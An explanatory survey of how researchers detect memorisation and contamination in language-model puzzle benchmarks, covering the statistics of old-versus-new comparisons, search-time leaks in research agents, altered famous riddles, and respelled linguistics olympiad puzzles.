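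If puzzles had been getting steadily harder, scores should have declined steadily before the cutoff, whereas recall should produce a sudden drop at the cutoff. Six of the nine models did better on the puzzles from 2021 to April 2026 than on the older ones, so there was no steady decline. That favours recall, though the 2021 to April 2026 group is very small.

In a larger run, however, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 52.6% of 749 puzzles from 2020 or earlier but only 43.1% of 130 puzzles from 2021 to 2024, all posted well before its cutoff. So about half of its 18-point drop may be unrelated to the cutoff. The recent puzzles may be harder, or the older ones may be easier to recall because more copies of them exist.

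The way the researchers selected puzzles probably made the newest group easier. The archive ends on 30 June 2026, and the benchmark includes only puzzles with an accepted answer. A puzzle from May or June could therefore be included only if somebody solved it within two months, while an older puzzle could have waited years. If the new puzzles are harder, they are harder despite this selection effect. Researchers could investigate by matching old and new puzzles by how long people took to solve them, much as MathArena uses contestants' scores.

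### Why 56 puzzles are too few

A score on a small set of puzzles depends partly on which puzzles happen to be in it. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which for a score *p* on *n* puzzles is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At an accuracy of 65%, it is 6.4 points for 56 puzzles and 3.7 points for 163. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√(6.4² + 3.7²) ≈ 7.4 points.

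By convention, a difference is statistically significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error, which is about 14.5 points here. GPT-6.1 Sol's drop of 10 points is well below that, so it is not significant. If a model really were 10 points worse on new puzzles, a comparison of this size would find a significant difference only about 27% of the time.

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power. For two groups of equal size, the number of puzzles needed in each is approximately

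n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²,

where *d* is the difference to be detected, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. For a 10-point gap near 65% accuracy, this gives

n = 7.84 × 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 / 0.10² ≈ 357,

or about 360 puzzles in each group. A 5-point gap would need four times as many.

Old puzzles are plentiful, so a tester could make that group much larger. Even with unlimited old puzzles, detecting a 10-point gap would take about 180 new ones. The site produced 56 suitable puzzles in two months. At that rate, 180 would take more than six months and 360 about thirteen. Developers will have released newer models by then, but a tester can still run the older models if they remain available. Their training cutoffs are fixed, so the supply of puzzles that are new to them keeps growing.

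Only the three largest drops, for Grok 4.7, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5, are more than twice their standard error. The puzzles may not have been new to Grok 4.7 and Sonnet 5.5. The third model, Sonnet 5, is the one that also did worse on puzzles from 2021 to 2024.

Drops in all nine scores are not much stronger evidence than a drop in one, because the models were all given the same 56 puzzles and tend to miss the same ones. When GPT-6.1 Sol missed a puzzle, Opus 5.5 missed it 73% of the time, compared with 28% of the time overall. A few unusually hard puzzles in the new group would have lowered all nine scores.

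This uncertainty also affects estimates of recall. Putting GPT-6.1 Sol's scores into the formula from the first section gives *m* = (0.767 − 0.667) / (1 − 0.667) = 0.30, which would mean it recalled 30% of the old puzzles. But its score on the new puzzles has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points either way, so *m* could be anywhere from zero to about 0.5, even if the two groups were equally hard.

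### Braingle: creative solutions that may be borrowed

In *Creativity or Brute Force?*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) focused more on how models solve puzzles than on whether they solve them. They used a program to collect puzzles and their answers from Braingle, then took the 250 mathematics puzzles and 250 logic puzzles that users rated hardest. Students from a university mathematics club removed the ambiguous ones, leaving 242 mathematics and 236 logic puzzles. The best model, OpenAI's o3, solved 79.6% of the mathematics puzzles and 68.4% of the logic puzzles.

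The researchers did not compare old and new puzzles. They argue instead that the models' room for improvement suggests the set is "not overly prone to data contamination". This argument is weak because a score below 100% shows only that a model did not recall every answer. A model that scored 79.6% could have reasoned its way to all of its correct answers, or recalled all of them. Singh's experiment showed that a model can score well below 100% even after heavy exposure.

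The conference slides for *Creativity or Brute Force?* describe the set as a test of "reasoning rather than recall" because the puzzles require little specialist knowledge. This makes a model less likely to succeed by knowing a theorem that others do not, but does not prevent it from recalling a puzzle's answer.

The study's main question was whether models find an insight that makes a puzzle easy or resort to brute force, an exhaustive search of the possibilities. In one puzzle, the solver has to arrange the digits 1, 1, 3, 3, 7, 7, 9 and 9 into an eight-digit prime number. The number must still be prime when reversed, and so must every pair of neighbouring digits, read in either direction. A brute-force solver could test all 2,520 arrangements. The solution on Braingle starts from the fact that a 9 can stand next to only a 7, since 19 reversed is 91, which is 7 × 13, and 39 and 99 are not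 prime either. This leaves a few candidates to check, and the answer is 97131379 or its reverse.

Han and colleagues had o3 classify each model's solutions by whether they used brute force. All the models solved many puzzles without brute force, and the larger models relied on it less. All of them also used brute force on some puzzles that Braingle's solutions solved without it.

Because models may have seen Braingle's solutions in training, the study gives better evidence that they sometimes miss short cuts than that they can discover them. A model that searches through thousands of cases when the published solution takes a short cut is clearly not reciting that solution, though it might still remember the final answer. If it produces an elegant solution instead, it may have found the insight itself or learned it from Braingle. The advantage of larger models is ambiguous for the same reason,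 since they may be better at reasoning, at remembering published solutions, or at both.

Another of the study's experiments is less vulnerable to contamination. The researchers took 14 puzzles that o3 had got wrong and showed models both solutions with the labels swapped, presenting the correct human solution as flawed and o3's wrong solution as correct. Models agreed that the human solution was wrong more than 60% of the time. Contamination cannot explain this failure, because having the right answer in the training data could only have made models more likely to object.

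Users must agree to share their contact information with Han and colleagues before they can download the dataset. This may keep some crawlers away from the new copy, but the puzzles and answers are still on the public website they came from.

### The NPR Sunday Puzzle: a weekly supply of new questions

The Sunday Puzzle has aired since 1987, hosted by the crossword editor Will Shortz. He ends each programme with a challenge for listeners to solve at home, and the answer airs the following week. Most challenges involve wordplay. In one, listeners must name a greeting used in another country and rearrange its letters to spell the capital of a neighbouring country. The answer is *ni hao*, which becomes Hanoi.

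*PhD Knowledge Not Required* (Wu, Lucchetti and colleagues, 2025) collected 594 of these challenges from thirteen years of transcripts. Each transcript contains the previous week's question and its answer. OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at 61%. OpenAI's smaller o3-mini scored 48% at its highest effort setting, and DeepSeek's R1 scored 36%. These models are now old, but the study's approach to contamination is still useful.

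Unlike the Braingle researchers, Wu and colleagues say plainly that models have "quite likely" trained on the transcripts. To test whether this affected accuracy, they assumed that the models had not seen challenges released since December 2024 and compared each model's accuracy on older and newer ones. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired scores by size and checks whether they lean in one direction, gave a *p*-value of 0.129. If the date made no difference, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 13% of the time, so the difference was not statistically significant.

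This result is even less conclusive than the one from Puzzling Stack Exchange. NPR sets one challenge a week and the study appeared in early 2025, so there were probably fewer than twenty new puzzles. With so few, only a very large effect would be detectable. The test also treats each model as a separate observation, although the models all answered the same questions. It can detect a consistent tendency across models on these puzzles, but it cannot show whether that tendency would hold for later puzzles.

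A more informative comparison in the study is between Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning, which scored 45%, and without it, which scored 18%. Both scores come from the same model with the same training data, so a difference in exposure to the transcripts cannot explain the gap. Some of the gain may come from retrieving answers the model has seen before, but most probably comes from trying out words and checking them against the clues. R1 also did far better than DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built it from, which scored 11%. That comparison is slightly weaker evidence because R1 had extra training.

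Even if R1 had trained on the transcripts, it evidently could not produce many of the answers on request. In one challenge, listeners had to find an eight-letter, three-syllable word with the letter I in each syllable but no long or short "I" sound. About 500 listeners sent in the correct answer, "daiquiri". R1 answered "queueing", which its output described as a stretch. R1 wrote "I give up" on 142 challenges, and on 50 it sometimes failed to finish reasoning within its limit of about 32,000 tokens.

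R1 was much better at recognising correct answers than at finding them. For 69 challenges that o1 solved but R1 never did, the researchers showed R1 a correct and an incorrect answer, and it chose the correct one 96% of the time. They conclude that models can often verify an answer they cannot find. This is plausible because wordplay is easy to check, but R1 might also have recognised answers from its training data. Repeating the test with challenges published after the training cutoff would help to separate these explanations.

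The NPR programme often reports how many listeners sent in the right answer, from a handful to well over a thousand. A tester could use these figures to pair each new challenge with old ones of similar difficulty, which the study did not do.

### Rewording puzzles from riddle sites

Some researchers altered old puzzles instead of waiting for new ones. For *BRAINTEASER*, Jiang, Ilievski and colleagues (2023) collected more than ten thousand puzzles from riddle websites and kept 373 that depend on abandoning a natural assumption. (Han and colleagues later gave their Braingle set the same name.) Because the models had probably trained on these websites, the researchers made two new versions of each puzzle, one that rewords the question but keeps its answer and one that uses the same trick in a new setting.

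In one original puzzle, a cowboy arrives in town on a Friday, stays two days and leaves on Wednesday. The answer is that his horse is named Wednesday. In the new setting, a pilot takes off from Los Angeles on Tuesday, flies for 48 hours and lands in Tokyo on Tuesday, because the plane is named Tuesday. A model that had only memorised the answer about the horse should fail on the new version.

ChatGPT chose the right option for 60.8% of the original puzzles of this kind, 59.3% of the reworded ones and 67.9% of those in a new setting, so there was no sign that familiar wording helped it overall. However, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the new settings made the puzzles easier, which could have hidden an effect of memorisation. In individual cases, models seemed to rely on memory. They correctly answered that a dog crossed a river without getting wet because the river was frozen, but missed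 the same answer when the puzzle was about a man.

ChatGPT got all three versions right for only 39.7% of the puzzles, compared with 88.9% for people. Its performance was inconsistent, but memorisation is only one possible cause. A model that solved each version independently at the rates above would get all three right only about 24% of the time, so ordinary unreliability could also produce a drop like this.

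### Looking up the answer during the test

A model with web access may find a puzzle's answer online even when the puzzle is too new for the model to recall. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on six medical benchmarks. They tested deep research agents, which answer a question by searching the web, reading pages and deciding what to search for next. Medical questions have the same weakness as riddles, since people copy exam questions and their answers onto revision sites and forums.

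The researchers looked for three kinds of leak: an agent's search results listing a site that hosts the benchmark or similar exam questions, the agent opening a page that contains the test question without the answer, and the agent opening a page that contains both. They identified suspicious sites by their web addresses, found copied questions by comparing text, and had a language model decide whether a page revealed the answer.

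Most of the tests used Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model from Alibaba, because it gives a full record of its searches. It found a page with both question and answer for 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older benchmark based on Indian entrance exams, and for 1 to 8% of the questions in each of the other five benchmarks. Such leaks were generally less common in newer benchmarks.

Finding the answer had a large effect. On MedMCQA, the agent's current answer was right 19% of the time just before it opened a page containing the correct answer and 79% of the time just after. These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference, because the researchers counted the agent as wrong whenever it had not yet proposed an answer. Finding only the question did not reliably help.

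The effect on overall scores is smaller and harder to estimate. Web search raised the agent's score on MedMCQA from 72.5% to 87.3%, and the agent answered about 95% of the leaked questions correctly. If those questions were as hard as the rest, the leaks account for roughly 5 of the 15 points gained, and legitimate research accounts for the others.

Wang and colleagues put the largest score inflation at 4%, on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test across many subjects. That figure seems to come from comparing the agent's score on all the questions, 24.8%, with its score on those whose search results included no suspicious site, 20.8%. But the agent found an explicit answer for only 3 of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points. The rest of the difference may be because the questions with suspicious sites in their results were easier.

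Frequent leaks do not always change the score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened a page with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on American medical licensing exams. It scored 97% without web search, so it had little to gain, and 99% with it. On a harder test, the same rate of leaks could make the score meaningless.

The simplest defence is to turn search off. Sharma and colleagues did this and confirmed from the logs that no model had requested a tool. Search has to stay on when the purpose is to test how well an agent does research. Testers can then block sites known to host the answers, but a short list will miss many of them. Wang and colleagues criticise an earlier study, by Ziwen Han and others, for looking only at the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, when answers also appear on forums, in question banks and on homework sites such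 as Chegg. Valyu, a commercial agent that seems to search a curated set of sources, found no answers to the MedQA questions, but it found answers to 78% of the questions in a benchmark built from articles in PubMed, a database of medical research.

Wang and colleagues recommend that developers publish every search an agent makes and every page it opens, so that testers can discard contaminated answers. They also suggest restricting access to benchmark data, which works only if the answers were never public. Their strongest proposal is a sandbox, a fixed collection of documents that every agent searches instead of the live web. This would suit the Sunday Puzzle well because some of its challenges invite listeners to use a dictionary or an atlas, and the sandbox could include both while leaving out the transcripts.

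## Famous riddles altered so that the known answer is wrong

Instead of waiting for new puzzles, testers can change a detail in a famous one so that the published answer is wrong, while keeping most of the wording. A model that still gives the old answer has probably recalled it, because nothing in the altered puzzle supports that answer.

In a common version of a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is three days after Friday, so the dates need no explanation. A model that still brings up the horse's name is answering the original riddle.

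*Misguided Attention*, an early collection of such puzzles by the GitHub user cpldcpu (2024), makes small changes to well-known riddles, paradoxes and thought experiments. For example, the original trolley problem asks whether to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In the altered version, the five people are already dead, so pulling the lever would kill one person and save no one.

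### Thirty riddles without their tricks

For *The Riddle Riddle*, researchers at Princeton University took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each, keeping the length and structure similar. In one altered riddle, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday. The researchers also changed "What do you call a fly without wings?", whose answer is "a walk", to ask about a fly with wings, so the correct answer is "a fly".

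The researchers asked each of nine models all 60 questions ten times, requesting one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the replies and classified each as a literal reading of the question or a search for a trick. A human marker checked 240 of the replies and agreed closely with Claude's decisions. The researchers also gave 100 adults six riddles each, three real and three altered, with no time limit.

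The last column of the table comes from a separate test of how many of the real riddles each model could complete nearly word for word.

| | Real riddles solved | Altered riddles solved | Real riddles completed from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | – |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
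| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

The altered riddles were easier than the originals for people but harder for every model. In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models treated the riddle as a trick question.

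The comparison with people is less direct than it looks, because most participants apparently had no old answer to distract them. The researchers discarded answers from participants who already knew a riddle, and had to do so only eight times. The participants' scores therefore show that the altered riddles are fairly easy, but not how well someone who knows the originals by heart would do.

### Linking the errors to memory

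A low score on altered riddles does not prove that a model memorized the originals, so the researchers also tested for memorization. They adapted a completion test that Wu and colleagues had used on mathematics questions, giving each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asking for the rest. All nine models could complete a riddle about an echo, which speaks without a mouth and hears without ears, but there were other riddles that no model could complete.

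The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and to fail the altered version. The researchers scored closeness from 0 to 1. An increase of one standard deviation in this score multiplied the odds of solving the original riddle by 1.43 and the odds of solving the altered one by 0.76. For a model with a 50% chance of solving either, this would change the chances to about 59% for the original and 43% for the altered version.

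These opposite effects are the study's best evidence that models recall the old answer, which would raise one score and lower the other. If the familiar riddles were just easier, or the models that remembered them were just more capable, both scores should rise. The analysis also accounted for some models and riddles having higher scores overall, which makes a difference in difficulty an unlikely explanation.

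The researchers also found that the models able to complete the most riddles solved the most real ones. This is weaker evidence, because a more capable model may be better at both remembering and reasoning.

A model can remember a riddle and still solve an altered version of it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the same share of the riddles, but Opus solved 34.6% of the altered versions and Gemini solved 86.0%. Gemini looked for a trick in about 3% of its replies to altered riddles, compared with 78% for Opus. A high score on altered puzzles therefore does not rule out memorization, because the model may have remembered the original answer and set it aside.

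### When the old trick still works

The researchers had planned to accept only one answer to each question, but after reading the replies they realised that some altered riddles also have a clever solution. A cowboy who arrives on Sunday and leaves on Monday could still own a horse named Sunday, so that answer also explains the riddle. They therefore accepted such answers in their main results, which raised people's scores from 77.4% to 80.5% on altered riddles and from 36.7% to 50.5% on real ones.

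Changing the marking rules after seeing the replies is often a bad sign, since it lets researchers choose the rules that suit them. Here the change worked against the researchers' hypothesis, because it slightly narrowed the gap between the models' performance on real and altered riddles. All nine models did worse on the altered riddles under either set of rules.

Some of the reference answers are still debatable. For an altered question about when Christmas ends, the only accepted answer is December 25, although many Christians count the season into January. In another, a girl is holding an open book and reading it, and the question is how she is using it. People rarely ask questions with answers this obvious, so looking for a trick is somewhat reasonable.

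### The same logic in a new setting

A model could also fail an altered puzzle because it cannot solve even the simplified problem. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They edited 97 well-known logic puzzles by hand so that each answer became obvious, and called the results "unpuzzles". All ten models they tested did worse on the unpuzzles than on the originals. OpenAI's o3 fell from 87.6% to 74.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 79.4% to 17.5%.

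For 64 of the puzzles, the researchers added a third version that kept the logic of the altered puzzle but changed the setting. In their chameleon puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The solver must work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

The chameleons can never all match. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the other by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. For all the chameleons to match, two of the counts must be zero, so their difference must also be zero. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4. None of these is a multiple of 3, so none can reach zero.

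The altered puzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all the chameleons are maroon. The third version has 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two different clubs meet, both switch to the third club. The Spurs and Arsenal fans can pair off in the same way, leaving only Chelsea fans.

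A model that fails both the chameleon and football-fan versions of the puzzle may not understand the problem. If it fails only the chameleon version, it can evidently handle the logic, and the familiar wording probably misled it. The table shows the scores on the 64 puzzles.

| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
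| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 41% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |

Every model did better when the setting was new. The gain gives a rough estimate of how often the old solution gets in the way. Let *u* be a model's accuracy on the altered puzzles and *c* its accuracy on the versions in a new setting. Suppose that the old solution takes over on a share *q* of the altered puzzles and always gives a wrong answer there, while the model solves the rest at the rate *c*. Then

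u = (1 − q)c, and therefore q = 1 − u/c.

This gives 1 − 33/52 = 0.37 for GPT-4o, 0.15 for o1 and 0.06 for o3.

The way Malek and colleagues chose their puzzles biases these estimates upwards. They told the people writing the altered puzzles to check that large models still gave the old solution or answer, and to try again if not. For the third version, they had a model rewrite the puzzle and discarded the rewrite if the same model then failed to solve it. Because the first filter favours puzzles that models fail and the second favours puzzles they solve, some gap would have appeared even if the wording made no difference. Using the same filter for both versions, or none at all, would have been fairer.

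The replies provide evidence that does not depend on this comparison. Four people read eight models' replies to all 97 altered puzzles, looking for material wrongly carried over from the original. They found it in 32 of o1's 39 wrong answers, and 22 of those were almost exactly the original solution. The filter probably made such replies more common, but it cannot explain why a model would write out the solution to a different puzzle.

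Some correct answers also reused reasoning from the original riddles. For the altered chameleon puzzle, o1 used an argument about remainders like the one that solves the original. It found that the argument no longer ruled out an all-maroon island and concluded that the answer was yes. It never mentioned that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off and turn maroon. The answer was right, but o1 had only shown that the remainders did not prevent an all-maroon island, not that the chameleons could reach that state.

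### Phantom Recall and its attempted remedies

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. The models solved nearly all the originals. On the altered puzzles, o3 did best at 59.7%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 54.4%. GPT-4o scored 29.5%, and five smaller open models scored between 22.1% and 49.7%. The researchers say people do much better but report no human scores.

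Some of the errors are hard to excuse. In one altered puzzle, a prisoner has to measure out 4 litres of water using jugs, one of which already holds exactly 4 litres. He doesn't need to pour anything, but one model answered that he needed to pour once. Another puzzle alters the riddle in which a condemned man must choose between a room of fires, a room of armed guards and a room of lions that have not eaten for three years. In the original, the lions are dead, so their room is safe. In the altered version, they have gone only three days without food. One model still chose the lions, explaining that they would probably be dead or too weak to hurt him.

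Other puzzles are questionable. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting its fur wet. The original answer, that the river is frozen, does not fit a hot day. The reference answer, that the dog is bald, replaces one trick with another, and a model that suggested a boat would get no credit for a good explanation.

To reduce such problems, the researchers rewrote 43 of the more open-ended questions so that they had fewer possible answers. In the new version of the dog puzzle, the question is whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald.

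A longer prompt raised accuracy on the altered puzzles by between 4.7 and 10.1 percentage points for the five open models. The best of them, Qwen, went from 49.7% to 56.4%. The prompt included instructions to read the problem twice, solve it step by step and check the result against the question. It banned memorised solutions and "standard" interpretations that the puzzle did not state, and it allowed the model to reply that information was missing.

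That is a useful gain for a change of prompt, but most of the errors remained. The prompt changed several things at once, so the gain may have come from the extra checking, the ban on memorised solutions or both.

### Is the model correcting a typing error?

Someone who knows the cowboy riddle and hears the Monday version may assume that the speaker has misremembered it. A model could likewise treat the change as a mistake and answer the original riddle. Detecting a mistake would still depend on recall of the original, but the wrong answer would be poor evidence that the model cannot reason.

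This objection also applies to the football version of the chameleon puzzle. Models have no famous original to restore in that version, so they should do better on it whether the familiar wording had confused them or only made them suspect an error. A puzzle written from scratch, such as the car wash question, avoids the objection because it has no famous original either.

One puzzle in *PHANTOM RECALL* shows that it can be reasonable to assume an altered riddle contains a mistake. Three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and, in the altered wording, "randomly pick the clockwise direction". The reference answer is that they cannot collide head-on, because they all walk the same way. But nobody can pick at random from one option, so the sentence reads like a mistake. One model explicitly reinterpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction" and gave the original riddle's answer of 3/4.

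A similar dispute over arithmetic problems supports the objection. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported that adding an irrelevant remark to school arithmetic problems cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a new run of the test with GPT-4o and two newer Claude models. Apple had not released its remarks, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, which produced almost the same drop. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the 945 remarks to be irrelevant. One rejected remark gave last month's sale price, which might leave a solver unsure which price to use.

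On the 117 remaining problems the drop almost disappeared, even for GPT-4o, so newer models cannot be the whole explanation. A language model chose which problems to keep, and it may have wrongly rejected some that confuse language models. When a second model made the selection, it kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%, and the drop was still too small to distinguish from zero. The result applies only partly to riddles, because altering a riddle changes its correct answer, while adding an irrelevant remark to a problem does not.

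The objection does not explain every error. In one puzzle from Malek and colleagues, four people and their supplies, weighing 290 kg in all, must cross a river. The original boat carries 100 kg, but the altered one carries 300 kg, so a single trip is enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up the weights correctly and noted that the total was within the limit. It then contradicted itself by claiming that they could not all go at once because the boat could carry only 300 kg, and answered five crossings. If it had silently corrected the new limit as a typing error, it would have used 100 kg instead.

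Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* that reasoning models often dismissed a changed condition as a typing or translation error, which they call "input distrust". For example, when a puzzle stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, a model treated the statement as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway.

The researchers gave Qwen3-32B altered competition mathematics problems and tested three versions of a hint to follow the question as written. On 34 problems from the AIME competition, the hints raised accuracy from 29.6% to between 36% and 43%, compared with 72.8% on the originals. On 50 problems from another set, accuracy rose from 30.6% to between 32% and 40.5%, compared with 85.5% on the originals. The altered problems may be harder, so the hints need not have restored the original scores, but the small gains suggest that the model's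 tendency to suspect errors in the question explains only part of the failure.

Testers can reduce this ambiguity. *The Riddle Riddle* demanded one definitive answer, which discouraged models from noting the resemblance to a famous riddle and answering both versions. A better test would state that the wording is intentional, or would separately count replies that point out the change. The ambiguity matters less to ordinary users, because someone who wants to know about the altered case gets the wrong answer either way, unless the model mentions its assumption.

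### Reasoning switched on

Reasoning can lower a model's score on altered puzzles, even though it gives the model time to notice the change. Jang and colleagues compared models with reasoning switched on and off, using 80 altered puzzles and 16 attempts at each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 73.3% without reasoning to 52.8% with it, and Qwen3-32B fell from 67.7% to 37.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 66% either way. The 80 puzzles use only ten basic ideas, so a few of those ideas could have a large effect on the scores.

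The models had generally recognized the change. A language model that read the opening of each reply judged that Qwen3-32B had understood the altered conditions in 96% of its attempts with reasoning. In a puzzle based on Fibonacci's rabbits, the rabbits were "permanently infertile", so their number should have stayed the same. The reasoning model interpreted this as temporarily infertile and reverted to the Fibonacci sequence.

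Stopping Qwen3-32B after 2,000 tokens of reasoning raised its accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to 51.5%, but lowered it on the original problems from 72.8% to 28.7%. The model needed long reasoning for the hard problems, but this also gave it more opportunity to return to a familiar solution.

Other comparisons that seem to favour reasoning are between models that differ in more than reasoning. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues attribute o3's lead over GPT-4o to thinking, although these are two different models. They also compare Claude Sonnet 4 with the older 3.5 Sonnet. In the study by Malek and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 53% on the 64 altered puzzles and its reasoning version scored 36%, while the newer o3 scored highest. Better models clearly handle altered puzzles better, but more reasoning does not always help.

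It is unclear how much reasoning contributed to Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 86.0% in *The Riddle Riddle*. The researchers say that none of the nine models used extended reasoning, but they explicitly switched it off only for Qwen. They left the others on their default settings, and Google's Pro models normally reason by default. Even if both Gemini models reasoned, that would not explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 47.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have read the questions more carefully, or it may have been trained on altered riddles, which had been public since at least 2024.

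The comparisons with reasoning on and off all use models from 2025, so they are a poor guide to the latest ones. In a more recent paper, *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) varied simple problems without changing their structure or difficulty. Reasoning models did clearly better than other models, but their scores still fluctuated strongly between variations. A single altered riddle is therefore weak evidence about any model, and testers should try several alterations of each puzzle and run each one more than once.

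## Linguistics olympiad puzzles rewritten in unfamiliar spelling

Testers can disguise a puzzle without altering its logic. Puzzles from linguistics olympiads, which are competitions for school students, suit this method well because their spelling can change completely while the grammar stays the same.

### Two ways to avoid the reasoning

In a typical olympiad puzzle, contestants see a few sentences in a language they have probably never seen before, with English translations. They work out the vocabulary and grammar, then translate new sentences. One puzzle from the 2013 UK Linguistics Olympiad (UKLO) is about Pali, an ancient literary language. Its clues include *mahāmatto nisīdati*, "the minister sits down", and the word *rājo*, "king", so contestants can translate *rājo nisīdati* as "the king sits down".

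The organisers design these puzzles to require no knowledge of linguistics or of the language. They also rarely repeat a language. *From Rosetta to Match-Up* (2026) counts 206 languages in the 235 puzzles that UKLO published between 2010 and 2025.

A model can answer a puzzle without inferring anything from the clues. It may know the language, as many large models know Welsh or Finnish, and translate directly. Or it may know the published solution, since the UK Linguistics Olympiad posts past puzzles and their answers on its website. Keeping a solution unpublished prevents a model from recalling it, but doesn't stop the model from translating a language it already knows.

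To reduce both risks, *LINGOLY* (Bean, Hellsten and colleagues, 2024) used puzzles in more than 90 languages, most of which have little written text for a model to learn from. But training data includes more and more text in such languages, so *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) disguised the languages by rewriting the puzzles in unfamiliar spelling.

### Changing the spelling but not the grammar

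The researchers started with 82 UKLO puzzles containing 1,005 separate answers. They replaced each language's name with "Language X" and removed geographic and cultural details that contestants did not need. They then wrote rules for each puzzle about which letters could replace which. A program chose replacements at random within those rules and applied them to every foreign word in the clues, questions and reference answers, leaving the English unchanged. It produced up to six new versions of each puzzle, which together with the originals gave 6,995 questions.

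A small invented language shows why the rules matter. The solver has to find the word for "boats".

| English | Original spelling | New spelling |
|---|---|---|
| house, houses | nel, nelki | dov, dovmu |
| river, rivers | vil, vilki | ruv, ruvmu |
| dog, dogs | dob, dobku | len, lenmi |
| stone, stones | mur, murku | tik, tikmi |
| boat, boats | tov, ? | ber, ? |

In the original, the plural ending is *-ki* after *e* or *i* and *-ku* after *o* or *u*, so the answer is *tovku*. This rule is natural because speakers pronounce *e* and *i* with the tongue forward and *o* and *u* with the tongue back and the lips rounded. The new spelling swaps *e* with *o* and *i* with *u*, and gives every consonant a new letter. The ending is now *-mu* after *o* or *u* and *-mi* after *e* or *i*, so the answer is *bermi*. The solver takes the same steps, but a model that knows the original language and answers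 *tovku* is wrong.

A careless replacement would spoil the puzzle. If the program exchanged *e* with *o* but left *i* and *u* alone, one ending would follow *o* and *i* and the other would follow *e* and *u*, so the solver would have to learn an arbitrary list instead of noticing a pattern. A real Turkish puzzle in the set has the same problem with four pairs of vowels, so its replacement rules can swap whole pairs but never split them.

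To preserve other kinds of clues, the program treats combinations such as *sh* as single letters and leaves people's names unchanged. It also keeps borrowed words that could help a solver. In a puzzle about the African language Taa, for instance, many contestants started by guessing that *bòkòsè* meant "box".

Even strict rules allow many respellings. The program arranges the letters of a group in a random cycle and replaces each letter with the next, so none stays the same. The nine consonants in the invented puzzle can form 8! = 40,320 such cycles.

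Each respelled puzzle deliberately keeps the original's solution steps and English sentences, so a model could still recognise it from the English and remember how the grammar works. The model would have to apply that knowledge to the new spelling, but it could directly recall any answers that are in English.

### How far scores fell

The best score fell from about 59% on the original puzzles to 48% on the respelled ones. The 48% came from OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 81% on the easiest puzzles and 31% on the hardest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44% with extended reasoning and 30% without it. These models are all from 2025, so current ones may do much better.

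Answers had to match the reference exactly. In the Central American language Ulwa, "your iguana", addressed to several people, is *kahmanama*. Claude Opus 4.1 answered *kahmana* and got no credit, although most of the letters were right. The strict marking is reasonable here because the clues already give *kahma*, "iguana", and the question tests whether the model can form the possessive.

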